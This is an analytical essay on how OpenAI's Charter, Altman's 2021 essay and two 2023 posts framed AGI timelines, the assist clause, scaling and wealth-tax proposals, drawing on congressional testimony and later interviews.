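# What OpenAI's leaders expected of AGI: reading the company's planning documents from 2018 to 2023

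## The four documents and how to read them

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2018 its stated mission has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that does most human work better than people can, benefits all of humanity. Between 2018 and 2023 the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published four texts about a future with AGI: the OpenAI Charter (April 2018), Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021), and two posts on OpenAI's website, "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023) and "Governance of superintelligence" (May 2023).

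The four documents come from people who were building the technology and who recorded their expectations at known dates. They are therefore useful evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought would happen, and of what the company had already committed to do when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. They are also hard to interpret, because they mix predictions, promises and advice to governments, often in the same paragraph, and because two of the four came out after ChatGPT had changed the company's position.

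### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return. It reported $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny part of the money in the next few years. Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The founders found it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach because AI had surprised people so often.

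OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it released the Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. That month, Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, described OpenAI's work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) lists new algorithms, tools for other researchers, policy work, safety research and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2.

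Less than a year later, the nonprofit changed its plan and set up a "capped-profit" company under its control that offered investors a limited return. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that the laboratory, which then had about 100 staff, would need to invest billions of dollars. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to read and write) with 175 billion parameters, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). When Altman's essay appeared in March 2021, he was running a company with investors and a large working model but no mass-market product.

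ChatGPT was that product, though few at OpenAI seem to have expected it. OpenAI (2022) introduced the chatbot as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. Willison (2023) quotes reporting that some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the chatbot reached a million users within five days. OpenAI wrote the two 2023 posts soon after this.

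OpenAI's leaders now divide the history in a similar way. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe a first phase of research toward AGI and a second in which OpenAI became a product company. They don't say when the change happened. The Charter clearly belongs to the research phase and the 2023 posts to the product phase, and the 2021 essay falls near the border between them.

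### Who wrote each text, and for whom

| Text | Date | Author | Length (approx.) | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | April 2018 | OpenAI, no names given | 430 words | Nonprofit laboratory |
| "Moore's Law for Everything" | 16 March 2021 | Sam Altman | 2,800 words | Capped-profit company, after GPT-3 |
| "Planning for AGI and beyond" | 24 February 2023 | Sam Altman, writing as "we" | 1,500 words | Maker of ChatGPT |
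| "Governance of superintelligence" | 22 May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | 800 words | Maker of ChatGPT |

The Charter is the most official of the four. OpenAI presented it as a strategy refined over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the "new company charter" on 10 April. Eight days later Clark offered the text to Congress as the document that governs how OpenAI approaches its mission, so lawmakers were among its intended readers almost from the start. Employees and investors became readers too in 2019, when OpenAI began having them all sign agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stake.

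"Moore's Law for Everything" is a personal essay that Altman published on his own website, and its opening words are "My work at OpenAI". It mostly argues for taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to American adults, and it is aimed at voters and politicians. Altman (2021) assured policymakers that those who took up the plan early would become enormously popular. He thanked 33 people for reviewing drafts, including Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, both founding members of OpenAI, and outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen. The reviewers did not necessarily agree with the essay, but the list shows that senior colleagues knew what Altman was predicting and that he did not keep these views apart from his work.

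It is less clear who is speaking in "Planning for AGI and beyond". OpenAI published it on the company's site, and "we" means OpenAI, but Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, attributed it to Altman as a statement by the chief executive. It is best read as company policy in Altman's words. The post was written for the general public, whom it invites to a "global conversation" about AGI, and for people in the AI field. It mildly criticizes some people in the field for thinking the risks are fictitious.

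Altman, Brockman and Sutskever signed "Governance of superintelligence" and thanked six others, including Zaremba. IT-Online gave the three signatories' titles as chief executive, president and chief scientist. The post appeared less than a week after Altman had urged regulation in testimony before Congress (DailyAI, *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*, 2023). Since most of it concerns international oversight, governments were the obvious audience.

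### Five terms

These texts define AGI in two ways. The 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2023 OpenAI wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition could in principle be tested by comparing the output of humans and AI systems in each occupation, but there is no equally plain test for being generally smarter. Altman's 2021 essay doesn't use the term and refers instead to software that can think and learn. A question such as "when did OpenAI expect AGI?" therefore means something slightly different in each text.

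In the May 2023 post, **superintelligence** means future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Some early coverage missed this distinction. DailyAI explained superintelligence as another name for AGI, and IT-Online compared it with today's systems instead of with AGI.

**Scaling** is the practice of improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It is based on a finding from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, quoted by the AI researcher Jason Wei, that the performance of language models improves smoothly as all three grow. This matters to forecasters because they can extend a smooth trend. But the trend is in how well a model predicts the next word, and it takes further argument to conclude that a model will be able to do "most economically valuable work".

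**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Clark described this aim to Congress in 2018, without using the word, as systems that act reliably and in line with their operators' intentions. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of moving from the first GPT-3, which only continued a text, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions.

**Takeoff** is the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. It could take decades, or far less time if AI systems speed up AI research. In the February 2023 post, OpenAI said it preferred a slower takeoff because it would be easier to make safe.

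### Forecasts, commitments and proposals

The four documents contain three kinds of statements about the future. A forecast is a statement that something will or may happen. A commitment binds OpenAI to do something or refrain from it. A proposal is about what governments or the industry should do, and binds nobody. The distinction matters because events can prove a forecast wrong and OpenAI can break a commitment, but a proposal is neither false nor broken if nobody adopts it.

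Each statement also needs a note of when it was written, any deadline it gives, its hedge and its condition. The wording ranges from a flat "will", through "we expect" and "likely", to "could" and "conceivable". The Charter calls the timeline to AGI "uncertain", which is barely a forecast. One sentence from each document is enough to show the procedure.

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The commitment is unhedged and has no deadline, but OpenAI may compete with anyone until that condition is met, and the Charter does not specify who decides when it is. Quoting the commitment without the condition makes it look like a promise not to race.

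In March 2021, Altman predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". This is a forecast, since he wrote "will" and attached no condition, and it fell due in March 2026. A fair score has to treat "that can think" separately, because anyone can check whether programs read contracts, but whether they think is a different sort of question.

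In the February 2023 post, OpenAI said it was important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale". A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The proposal has no date and doesn't specify the scale, and OpenAI did not commit in that sentence to showing any government its own training runs.

The May 2023 sentence is the easiest to misquote. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which has three signatories, called it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This forecast has a deadline of May 2033, but it would not be refuted if no such systems existed by then, because "conceivable" only means that the signatories could not rule them out. Two days after publication, DailyAI reported that the signatories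 considered this milestone "achievable", which is a stronger claim.

Some sentences are hard to sort. "Will" is a prediction when Altman writes about computer programs but a promise in the Charter's "We will actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions", so the subject of the verb matters as much as the verb. The meaning of "we" also varies. In the Charter it means OpenAI. In the 2021 essay it usually means American society, so "we could do something called the American Equity Fund" doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. In the May 2023 post it switches between humanity and the company, sometimes within a few lines.

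The hardest statement to classify is about OpenAI's own conduct. The Charter predicts that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Since OpenAI decides what it publishes, this is arguably a policy announcement worded as a prediction. It is still best to count it as a forecast, because OpenAI would have broken no promise by publishing everything. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, uses a looser standard. It annotates the Charter clause by clause as a set of commitments, and even treats "we'll strive to lead" as a commitment to lead in technical capabilities. A reader who starts from that list will find many more broken promises than one who counts only what OpenAI bound itself to do.

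### The problem of hindsight

A text from 2023 cannot by itself show what anyone believed in 2021. By February 2023, OpenAI's leaders knew that ChatGPT had succeeded far beyond their colleagues' bets, and even honest people tend to remember having expected an outcome once they know it. The two 2023 posts therefore count as evidence of earlier beliefs only where an earlier document has the same content. The assist clause meets this test because OpenAI mentioned it in February 2023 and had already included it in the 2018 Charter.

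Altman's recollections about scaling show how much this check can matter. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that after its 2017 research results the laboratory knew it had to scale them up with massive computing power. He told the podcast 20VC that one of his two reasons for starting OpenAI was that deep learning got better with scale. But in 2015 the founders wrote that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their billion dollars over the next few years, and in 2019 OpenAI reported a decision to "scale much faster than we'd planned when starting". The 2019 post broadly supports Altman's memory of 2017. He may well have believed in scaling from the start, but the founders had badly underestimated how much would be needed.

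OpenAI's policy of releasing products early is a clearer case, because someone who read only the February 2023 post would date the policy much too early. The post presents releasing successively stronger systems, now known as iterative deployment, as the best way to prepare for AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the policy one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, and traced it to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. He considered that worry misplaced "in retrospect". But in March 2019 OpenAI was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

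Later accounts can also exaggerate a change of mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI said in a blog post that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment. Yet in February 2023 OpenAI had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Either OpenAI changed its mind before then, or the later account oversimplified its earlier view.

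Web pages also change, so readers need to know which version of a text they have as well as when it was first published. In the founding announcement now on OpenAI's site, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". OpenAI has also added a note to the February 2023 post warning that its description of the company's structure is out of date. The note is dated 28 October 2025 in the copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The Charter has changed less. On 7 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released, it had the same clauses as it does now, and only the introductory line was different.

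## What the 2018 Charter says about AGI and when it might come

The Charter consists of a short preamble, a statement of OpenAI's mission and four headed sections: "Broadly distributed benefits", "Long-term safety", "Technical leadership" and "Cooperative orientation". It mentions no year. The only future period it mentions is the two years in the assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. Readers have to infer what OpenAI expected from what it thought worth promising, then compare that with what two of its staff told Congress in the eleven weeks after the Charter was published.

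### Drafting and reception

OpenAI released the Charter on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki, and did not say who drafted it. Greg Brockman gave a brief first-hand account of its origin in an interview that VentureBeat published on 25 June, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). He described the document as two years' worth of policy research into what safe and responsible AI development means. The next day he testified to Congress with a copy in front of him and again said the work had taken two years. That would mean it began in the spring of 2016, a few months after OpenAI's founding. The Charter therefore probably records views that had been forming for some time, rather than a quick response to Musk's departure in February 2018.

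Early readers of the Charter focused on different parts of it. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI" and described its mission as developing such systems. This description conveyed OpenAI's ambition but omitted its statement that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

In June, Brockman emphasized safety instead, telling lawmakers that three of the Charter's four sections contained OpenAI's views on safe and responsible development. He left out "Technical leadership", in which OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The text supports both readings, and most later arguments about the Charter are about how they fit together.

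### What each clause implies

The Charter defines AGI by whether machines outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't require a machine to understand anything or resemble a human mind. But the quoted phrase is ambiguous. It could mean the majority of all work that has economic value, which would include a great deal of physical labour, or it could mean the work that is worth the most, such as science and running businesses. A system could meet the second standard years before the first.

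At the June hearing, Congressman Randy Weber read this phrase back to Brockman and asked what it meant (transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Brockman's first examples were starting companies and similar "very high intellectual work", which suggests the second meaning. He then added cleaning up disaster sites, which needs a machine with a body. He also conceded that the field had no agreed definition of AGI.

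On either reading, the definition is demanding. The systems must outperform people, not just match them, and they must be "highly autonomous", which seems to exclude even a very capable assistant that needs a person to direct it. The definition itself also more or less implies an upheaval in the labour market, yet the Charter doesn't mention jobs or wages, which Altman discussed three years later.

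OpenAI wrote in the Charter's preamble that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain", which is consistent with expecting AGI in five years or in fifty. The Charter also sets out how OpenAI would treat a rival close to building AGI. OpenAI would have had no reason to decide this in advance if it thought AGI was a century away, so it must have thought AGI might arrive within the organisation's lifetime. We can infer very little from this about how likely OpenAI thought that was. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of AGI within fifteen years might have written exactly the same text.

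In the Charter, OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources" and promised in the same sentence to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI evidently expected AGI to be expensive and the money to come from people with interests of their own. The Charter gives no figure, but Brockman said at the hearing that OpenAI's latest game-playing system had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines and that universities would struggle to get access to anything similar.

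He was more specific about the rewards in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He said AGI might create as much value as 100 Microsofts or more, and argued that returns beyond some point should not belong exclusively to a small group. This is very close to the reasoning behind a capped-profit company, a structure OpenAI announced nine months later.

The Charter's plainest forecast is undated: "We believe that AI will have broad societal impact before AGI." This implies a gradual build-up, with society having to deal with AI long before any system meets the definition of AGI. Brockman gave Congress examples that he placed before AGI on a "spectrum" of generality: automated experiments in chemistry and neuroscience, help with designing drugs and software, surgery more precise than a human surgeon's, and fleets of self-driving cars and drones coordinated across a city. He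 expected change to speed up as AGI approached, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ more from 2018 than 2018 did from the 1500s.

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race" that left too little time to make the systems safe. This fear implies that OpenAI expected more than one project to be within reach of AGI at about the same time. It also implies that people would be able to recognise the late stage when they were in it, and that some of the safety work would still be unfinished by then.

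This worry is in tension with the promise of technical leadership, since a laboratory that insists on being at the cutting edge adds to the competition. OpenAI's answer was that it could not influence how AGI went if it fell behind, though every other laboratory could say the same. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether one more competitor makes AGI arrive sooner. Brockman told Weber "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline", because so many parties were involved. If he was right, OpenAI gained influence by competing, with little downside, but if he was wrong, it was helping to create the conditions it feared.

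The Charter says OpenAI expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI must therefore have expected its work to become dangerous in other people's hands at some point before AGI, while it continued to do that work itself. When Representative Debbie Lesko asked about espionage, Brockman explained that AI had grown out of a few academic labs where everyone published, and that deciding what to keep back was "a new muscle". Each company was making that decision for itself, and OpenAI first did so in 2019, with GPT-2. The Charter gives no reasons for publishing less other than safety and security, and it doesn't mention keeping results from competitors.

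The Charter gives no date for AGI and no technical route to it. It never uses the words "neural network", "deep learning" or "computing power", and it doesn't mention language models, robots, games, governments, products or anything that might come after AGI. Because of these omissions, nobody had to revise it when OpenAI moved from playing Dota 2 to building chatbots. But for the same reason, nobody can cite it to show that OpenAI foresaw ChatGPT, or that its leaders had already settled on scaling as the way to AGI.

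### The assist clause

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" on terms to be set in case-by-case agreements. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The two-year figure is the closest the Charter comes to giving a number in its account of AGI.

This is a demanding condition. If a project has the same chance, *p*, of succeeding in each year, its chance of failing in both years is (1 − *p*)². The trigger requires that chance to be below one half, so *p* must be greater than 1 − √0.5, or about 29% a year.

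A forecaster whose median is ten years thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive within that time. If the yearly chance *p* is constant, then (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 6.7%. The chance of AGI within two years is then 1 − 0.5^(2/10), or about 13%. The same calculation works for any median.

| Median time to AGI | Chance each year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 50% |
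| 3 years | 21% | 37% |
| 5 years | 13% | 24% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 13% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 6.7% |

The constant chance is a simplification, and for long timelines it probably overstates the chance of AGI arriving soon. Someone who expects AGI in ten years usually thinks that several problems must be solved first, and so would put less than 13% on the next two years. The threshold doesn't depend on this simplification, because a better-than-even chance within two years means a median of less than two years, however the probability is spread.

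So the clause would have no effect during most of the period in which laboratories compete. Someone whose median estimate for AGI was five years away would have seemed very optimistic to most people in the hearing room in 2018, yet would still have given less than half the probability the clause required. OpenAI could expect AGI within the decade and compete hard with everyone else without breaking its promise.

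Switching so late can be defended, because nobody can tell many years ahead which project will get there, and a laboratory that stood aside early might be helping the wrong one. But it leaves very little time. If the yearly chance is 29%, AGI has about a one-in-six chance of arriving within six months of the trigger, before two organisations could plausibly have merged their teams and agreed on how to test the system. A two-year trigger also fits badly with Brockman's advice to Congress that projects should take steps to avoid an uncoordinated race "well in advance" of AGI, and that they needed to be able to "come together under one roof in some form" before anyone built it.

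The clause also contains terms that OpenAI did not define, such as "success," and small differences in their meaning can reverse the result. Suppose two rival projects are equally advanced, and everyone agrees there is an 80% chance that at least one of them will build AGI within two years. If success means getting there first, each project has a 40% chance and neither meets the condition. If it means building AGI at all, and the two projects' chances are independent, each has a chance of about 55% and both meet it. OpenAI would then have to decide which one to help, or whether to help both. If success means building AGI *safely*, all of these chances are lower.

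"Value-aligned" is no clearer. Brockman used the phrase in his testimony without explaining whose values he meant. A careful laboratory that intended to keep most of the profits might count as safety-conscious but not value-aligned, since the Charter says so much about broad benefit. OpenAI explained "close" only with the two-year example, which it qualified with "typical" and "might". "Before we do" is also unclear. If OpenAI gave a rival a 55% chance of success and itself 60%, it could argue that the rival wasn't ahead and that the clause didn't apply.

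The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival project qualifies for OpenAI's help. By default OpenAI would decide, though it probably couldn't see the rival's best results. The Charter provides no outside body to appeal to and no procedure for a rival that thinks it qualifies. The rival would also have to want the help, since the details depend on an agreement. Some vagueness was unavoidable in 2018, when nobody knew what a project close to AGI would look like. But OpenAI didn't need to know that to name a judge or promise to publish its estimates.

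### What OpenAI told Congress in 2018

Jack Clark testified to Congress nine days after the Charter came out. In his own text, he did not mention AGI or give a date for any future capability. He concentrated on ethical norms, the workforce and ways of measuring progress. The copy of the Charter he enclosed begins at the mission statement, so it omits the sentence about an uncertain timeline.

Clark did expect progress, "if anything", to accelerate, because the advances since 2012 had all relied on the same basic machinery, much of it in the public domain and able to run on widely available hardware. Image recognition had gone from about 85% accuracy to about 98% in five years. He relied on other people's forecasts for the effect on jobs, and pointed out how badly they disagreed. The consultancy McKinsey thought automation could destroy between 400 million and 800 million jobs by 2030, and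 create between 555 million and 890 million. Clark's silence on AGI is weak evidence of what he believed about it, because the hearing was about AI and public policy, as was nearly all of the document he attached.

Brockman was much more direct on 26 June, before two subcommittees of the House science committee. One section of his written statement, titled "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected", is the fullest public explanation of OpenAI's thinking from the year of the Charter. He wrote that AI systems are built on data, computing power and algorithms, and argued that the first two were quickly becoming less of a constraint.

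On data, Brockman pointed out that new systems depended less on hand-labelled examples. Some could generate their own data, like OpenAI Five, the laboratory's Dota 2 system, which played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Others could learn from ordinary text, and one of OpenAI's recent neural networks had learned from 7,000 books. This was presumably the first GPT. He mentioned it only to make the point about data, and chose OpenAI Five as the achievement to show Congress.

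Brockman cited an OpenAI study which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's Law, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period. Brockman expected the faster growth to continue for at least five more years using proven hardware. He compared it to a phone battery whose life had grown from one day to 800 years and would reach 100 million years five years later. That last step implies a further increase of about 125,000 times by the middle of 2023, a far more precise forecast than anything in the Charter.

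Brockman could not make the same argument about the third input. He said OpenAI did not know whether all this computing power, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI. He had similarly told VentureBeat that everything OpenAI had made so far used simple ideas, and that he couldn't say whether those ideas would go further or break down. He was right to acknowledge this gap, because rapid growth in two inputs shows that two obstacles are shrinking, but not that they are the only ones. The growth also depended partly on money, since one of its two causes was that researchers had learned to train a system on many computers at once, which someone had to pay for. Given this testimony, the Charter's line about "substantial resources" seems less like boilerplate.

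Others at the hearing had longer timelines. Barbara Comstock, who chaired it, said in her opening that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, thought it unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked Brockman to explain the difference.

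According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, Brockman replied that too much of the debate rested on emotion or intuition, and returned to the growth in computing power. He said the trend meant that nobody could rule out AGI happening soon, but not that it would. For the next five years, he said, "we're in a fog and it's hard to make confident projections". Persons answered that many in the field were mildly sceptical about the pace, because the problems were extremely complex and human intelligence was neither well defined nor well understood.

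The two men disagreed less than Lipinski supposed, since someone can think that AGI will most likely take decades and also that it could conceivably arrive in five years. Brockman's testimony shows that OpenAI thought other people were too sure AGI was far off, and that this was one of its reasons for working on AGI. His written statement gives this reason directly, saying that the challenges of AGI were neglected and "may happen sooner than is commonly believed". But he never gave a median or a probability, so his testimony doesn't show that OpenAI expected AGI soon.

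Brockman's remark about fog raises a problem for the assist clause. The clause needs somebody to judge when a particular project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but in June 2018 Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Congress that confident projections would be hard for the next five. By his own account, then, OpenAI could not yet confidently make the kind of estimate on which its promise to assist another project depended. A project's own engineers might see further than that, but OpenAI would be looking at a rival from outside. Brockman's main recommendation to lawmakers was to start measuring progress in AI, so that planning could rest on forecasts instead of intuition.

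## What Sam Altman predicted in "Moore's Law for Everything"

Less than three years after Brockman's remark about fog, Altman published predictions for the next five years and the decades after. He used them to argue for taxing companies and land, because he expected their owners to receive a larger share of income as software took over people's work.

### The dated predictions

Altman's dated predictions all appear in three sentences near the start of the essay. He expected some abilities within five years, others within ten, and the rest in "the decades after that".

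| What AI would do | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Read legal documents | March 2026 | "will" |
| Give medical advice | March 2026 | "will" |
| Do assembly-line work | March 2031 | "will" |
| Become companions | March 2031 | "maybe even" |
| Do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries | None | "will" |

Altman hedged only the prediction about companions. But his predictions are less bold than they sound, because he didn't specify how well the programs would do these tasks or how widely they would be used. A program that gave mediocre medical advice to a few thousand people would meet the prediction as worded. Industrial robots had worked on assembly lines for decades by 2021, so he presumably meant machines that learn the work instead of repeating fixed movements, though he didn't write that.

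Altman expected the price of many kinds of labour to "fall toward zero" once "sufficiently powerful AI" joined the workforce. A reader could accept every row of the table and still doubt that wages would collapse, because that also requires AI to do a job so well and so cheaply that most employers stop paying people to do it. In May 2026, Altman admitted that white-collar jobs had disappeared more slowly than he had expected, according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026).

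The link between the early predictions and "almost everything" is what Altman called "a recursive loop of innovation", in which smart machines help people make smarter machines. He gave the loop no date, but he was sure it would speed up progress. Without that acceleration, there would be little reason to expect the hardest jobs to follow the easy ones within a few decades. He was slightly more concrete in an interview with Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. In the transcript, *The Future of AI Research with Sam Altman of Open AI* (2021), Altman looks forward to models that can show researchers what data is missing, after which things could improve "very quickly".

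The essay gives little evidence for these predictions. Altman called the trendlines "clear" but showed none for AI. He compared 2021 with the world 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years earlier, which supports the general idea that technology has been speeding up but isn't evidence of what software will do for lawyers by 2026. He called the revolution "unstoppable" and left out both Brockman's measurements of computing power and Brockman's warning that there might not be enough of it.

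Altman seems to have been uneasy about his dates. In the interview Scale AI posted three months after the essay, Wang asked him where the field would be in five years. "I don't like to make public predictions with timelines on them," Altman replied. He refused again when Wang asked if AI would soon be writing code. He would only describe a possible next step, a system perhaps a hundred times smarter than GPT-3 and 10,000 times more reliable, with a memory of its past conversations.

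Altman thought AI could give everybody excellent teaching and medical care "pretty soon", but he imagined "GPT-7" doing this, four versions after the model OpenAI had at the time. This suggests that the medical advice he expected by 2026 was more modest than excellent care for everyone.

Wang also asked whether OpenAI had achieved more in its first five years than Altman had expected. Altman joked about his "delusional" self-confidence and said he had thought it would go "exactly like this". But he had already told Wang that the power of large unsupervised models, which learn from raw data without human labels, had surprised most of the world, "ourselves included".

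### Prices that halve every two years

The essay's title extends Moore's Law, under which chips had doubled in power for the same price about every two years, to the rest of the economy. Altman asked readers to imagine "a world where, for decades," housing, education, food, clothing and everything else became half as expensive every two years. After ten years, or five halvings, prices would have fallen by a factor of 32, and a $320,000 house would cost $10,000. After twenty years the factor would be 1,024.

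He called this a "rallying cry" and wrote that technology "can deliver" it, which is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that it would happen. Similarly, he wrote that computer programs *will* give medical advice within five years, but only that "we can imagine" AI doctors that diagnose better than any human. People who quote the second statement as a forecast for 2026 are wrongly applying the five-year deadline to it.

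Altman explained how prices might fall so far. In his example, robots build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on the site. The house then costs little more than renting the robots, and if other robots built those robots, the rent is low too. He assumes you already own the land, which robots can't make more of. Land would therefore become relatively more expensive as other things got cheaper, and this is one of Altman's reasons for wanting to tax it.

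A year later he was less careful. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, invited him to discuss the essay at its first seminar of 2022, where the chair, the economist Anton Korinek, asked what the title meant. "The cost of intelligence will fall by half every two years," Altman answered, or every 18 months in another version of Moore's Law. The transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), therefore contains a real forecast, but a narrower one, because he meant the price of getting a task done that takes a lot of thought. Korinek restated this as halving the cost of everything or doubling the economy every two years, and Altman did not object.

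By February 2025 he thought that even a halving every 18 months was far too slow. Willison (2025) quotes him as writing that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A halving every 18 months is a fall of only 1.6 times a year. But his figure is for the price of using a model of fixed ability, and we can infer little from it about the price of a house.

### The American Equity Fund

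Altman's proposed American Equity Fund would take 2.5% of the value of every large company each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment in shares and dollars. The critic Dave Karpf called the essay "a manifesto of sorts" and thought nobody had properly stress-tested it. The fund is the easiest part of the essay to test, because Altman gave all his inputs.

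He started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax would make them less attractive to own. The calculation is:

(2 × $50 trillion + 2 × $30 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year

$3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600 each

Altman gave the result as about $13,500. Of the $13,600, companies would supply $8,500 in shares and landowners $5,100 in cash.

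Hardly any of the projected payment depends on AI. Altman assumed that companies would double in value in ten years, which means growth of 7.2% a year, a rate he took from the average of the past century. He allowed land to rise "somewhat faster than the historical rate" because people would begin to understand what AI would do. If land rose by only 50%, the payment would still be $12,325, and if neither asset grew, it would be $6,800. Altman wrote that the dividend "could be much higher if AI accelerates growth", so he knew he had left such growth out. The payment is the most precise number in the essay, but it is an estimate of what a wealth tax would raise if the next decade resembled the previous ten decades, so we can't infer from it how much growth Altman expected from AI.

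Altman did expect AI to make the money go further, and wrote that $13,500 would have "much greater purchasing power" in ten years. If all prices halved every two years over that period, it would buy what $432,000 bought in 2021. Altman doesn't mention this, and he surely would have if he had considered it a forecast.

The date also depends on AI. To soften the transition, Altman suggested that the full 2.5% rate should apply only after the economy had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. The economy's most recent 50% growth had taken 13 years, or about 3.2% a year. At that pace, if the law had passed on the day the essay came out, the tax would have reached its full rate in 2034, three years after the decade ended. Reaching it within ten years would require growth of 4.1% a year. Altman expected no difficulty, since "growth will be extremely rapid" once AI starts to arrive.

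The weakest input is probably the 15% fall in value, which Altman simply called reasonable. Suppose a piece of land earns its owner 5% of its price each year. A buyer who wants to earn 5% after paying a 2.5% tax needs the land to yield 7.5% of the price, so the price must fall by a third. The price would fall by only 15% if the land yielded about 14% a year. The same reasoning applies to companies, because the new shares would dilute the old ones. If land and companies both lost a third of their value, the payment would still be large, at about $10,700.

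### Altman and Gale at the GovAI seminar

At the seminar, Korinek first asked how OpenAI would get from large language models to AGI, and when. Altman replied that some people thought scaling up those models would be enough, but that OpenAI did not consider this the most likely path. "I don't think our current techniques will scale without new ideas," he said, according to GovAI. He wanted models that could handle more than text, work toward complex goals over long periods, choose their own training data, run experiments, or "call a smart friend". He wasn't sure of a timeline and would say only that this would be the most important century.

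The 2021 essay gave a date for programs that read contracts, but this answer from early 2022 shows that the essay should not be read as a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Altman would not give a date for AGI, and he thought OpenAI still lacked some of the ideas it needed. His answer also complicates the story that OpenAI had believed in scaling all along, because he expected much larger models to be part of the solution, along with new research and a great deal of engineering.

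Altman also told the seminar that AGI would not arrive in a day or a week. He expected an accelerating process, and he wanted OpenAI to keep releasing systems along the way so that society had time to adapt. In an interview Scale AI posted in 2021, he had already guessed that there would be no "single moment in time", though he called this "pure speculation". The gradual view of AGI in OpenAI's February 2023 post therefore predates ChatGPT, since Altman had expressed it in public at least twice before ChatGPT's release.

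He then told the audience that he considered his technological predictions "better than average" and his economic and policy predictions "probably bad", and that he was well out of his depth on policy. This was candid, but the two kinds of prediction are hard to separate, because the essay's argument for a new tax depends on economic predictions of falling wages, falling prices and rapid growth. A reader who discounts the economic and policy predictions is left with little more than the list of tasks, the loop and the falling cost of intelligence.

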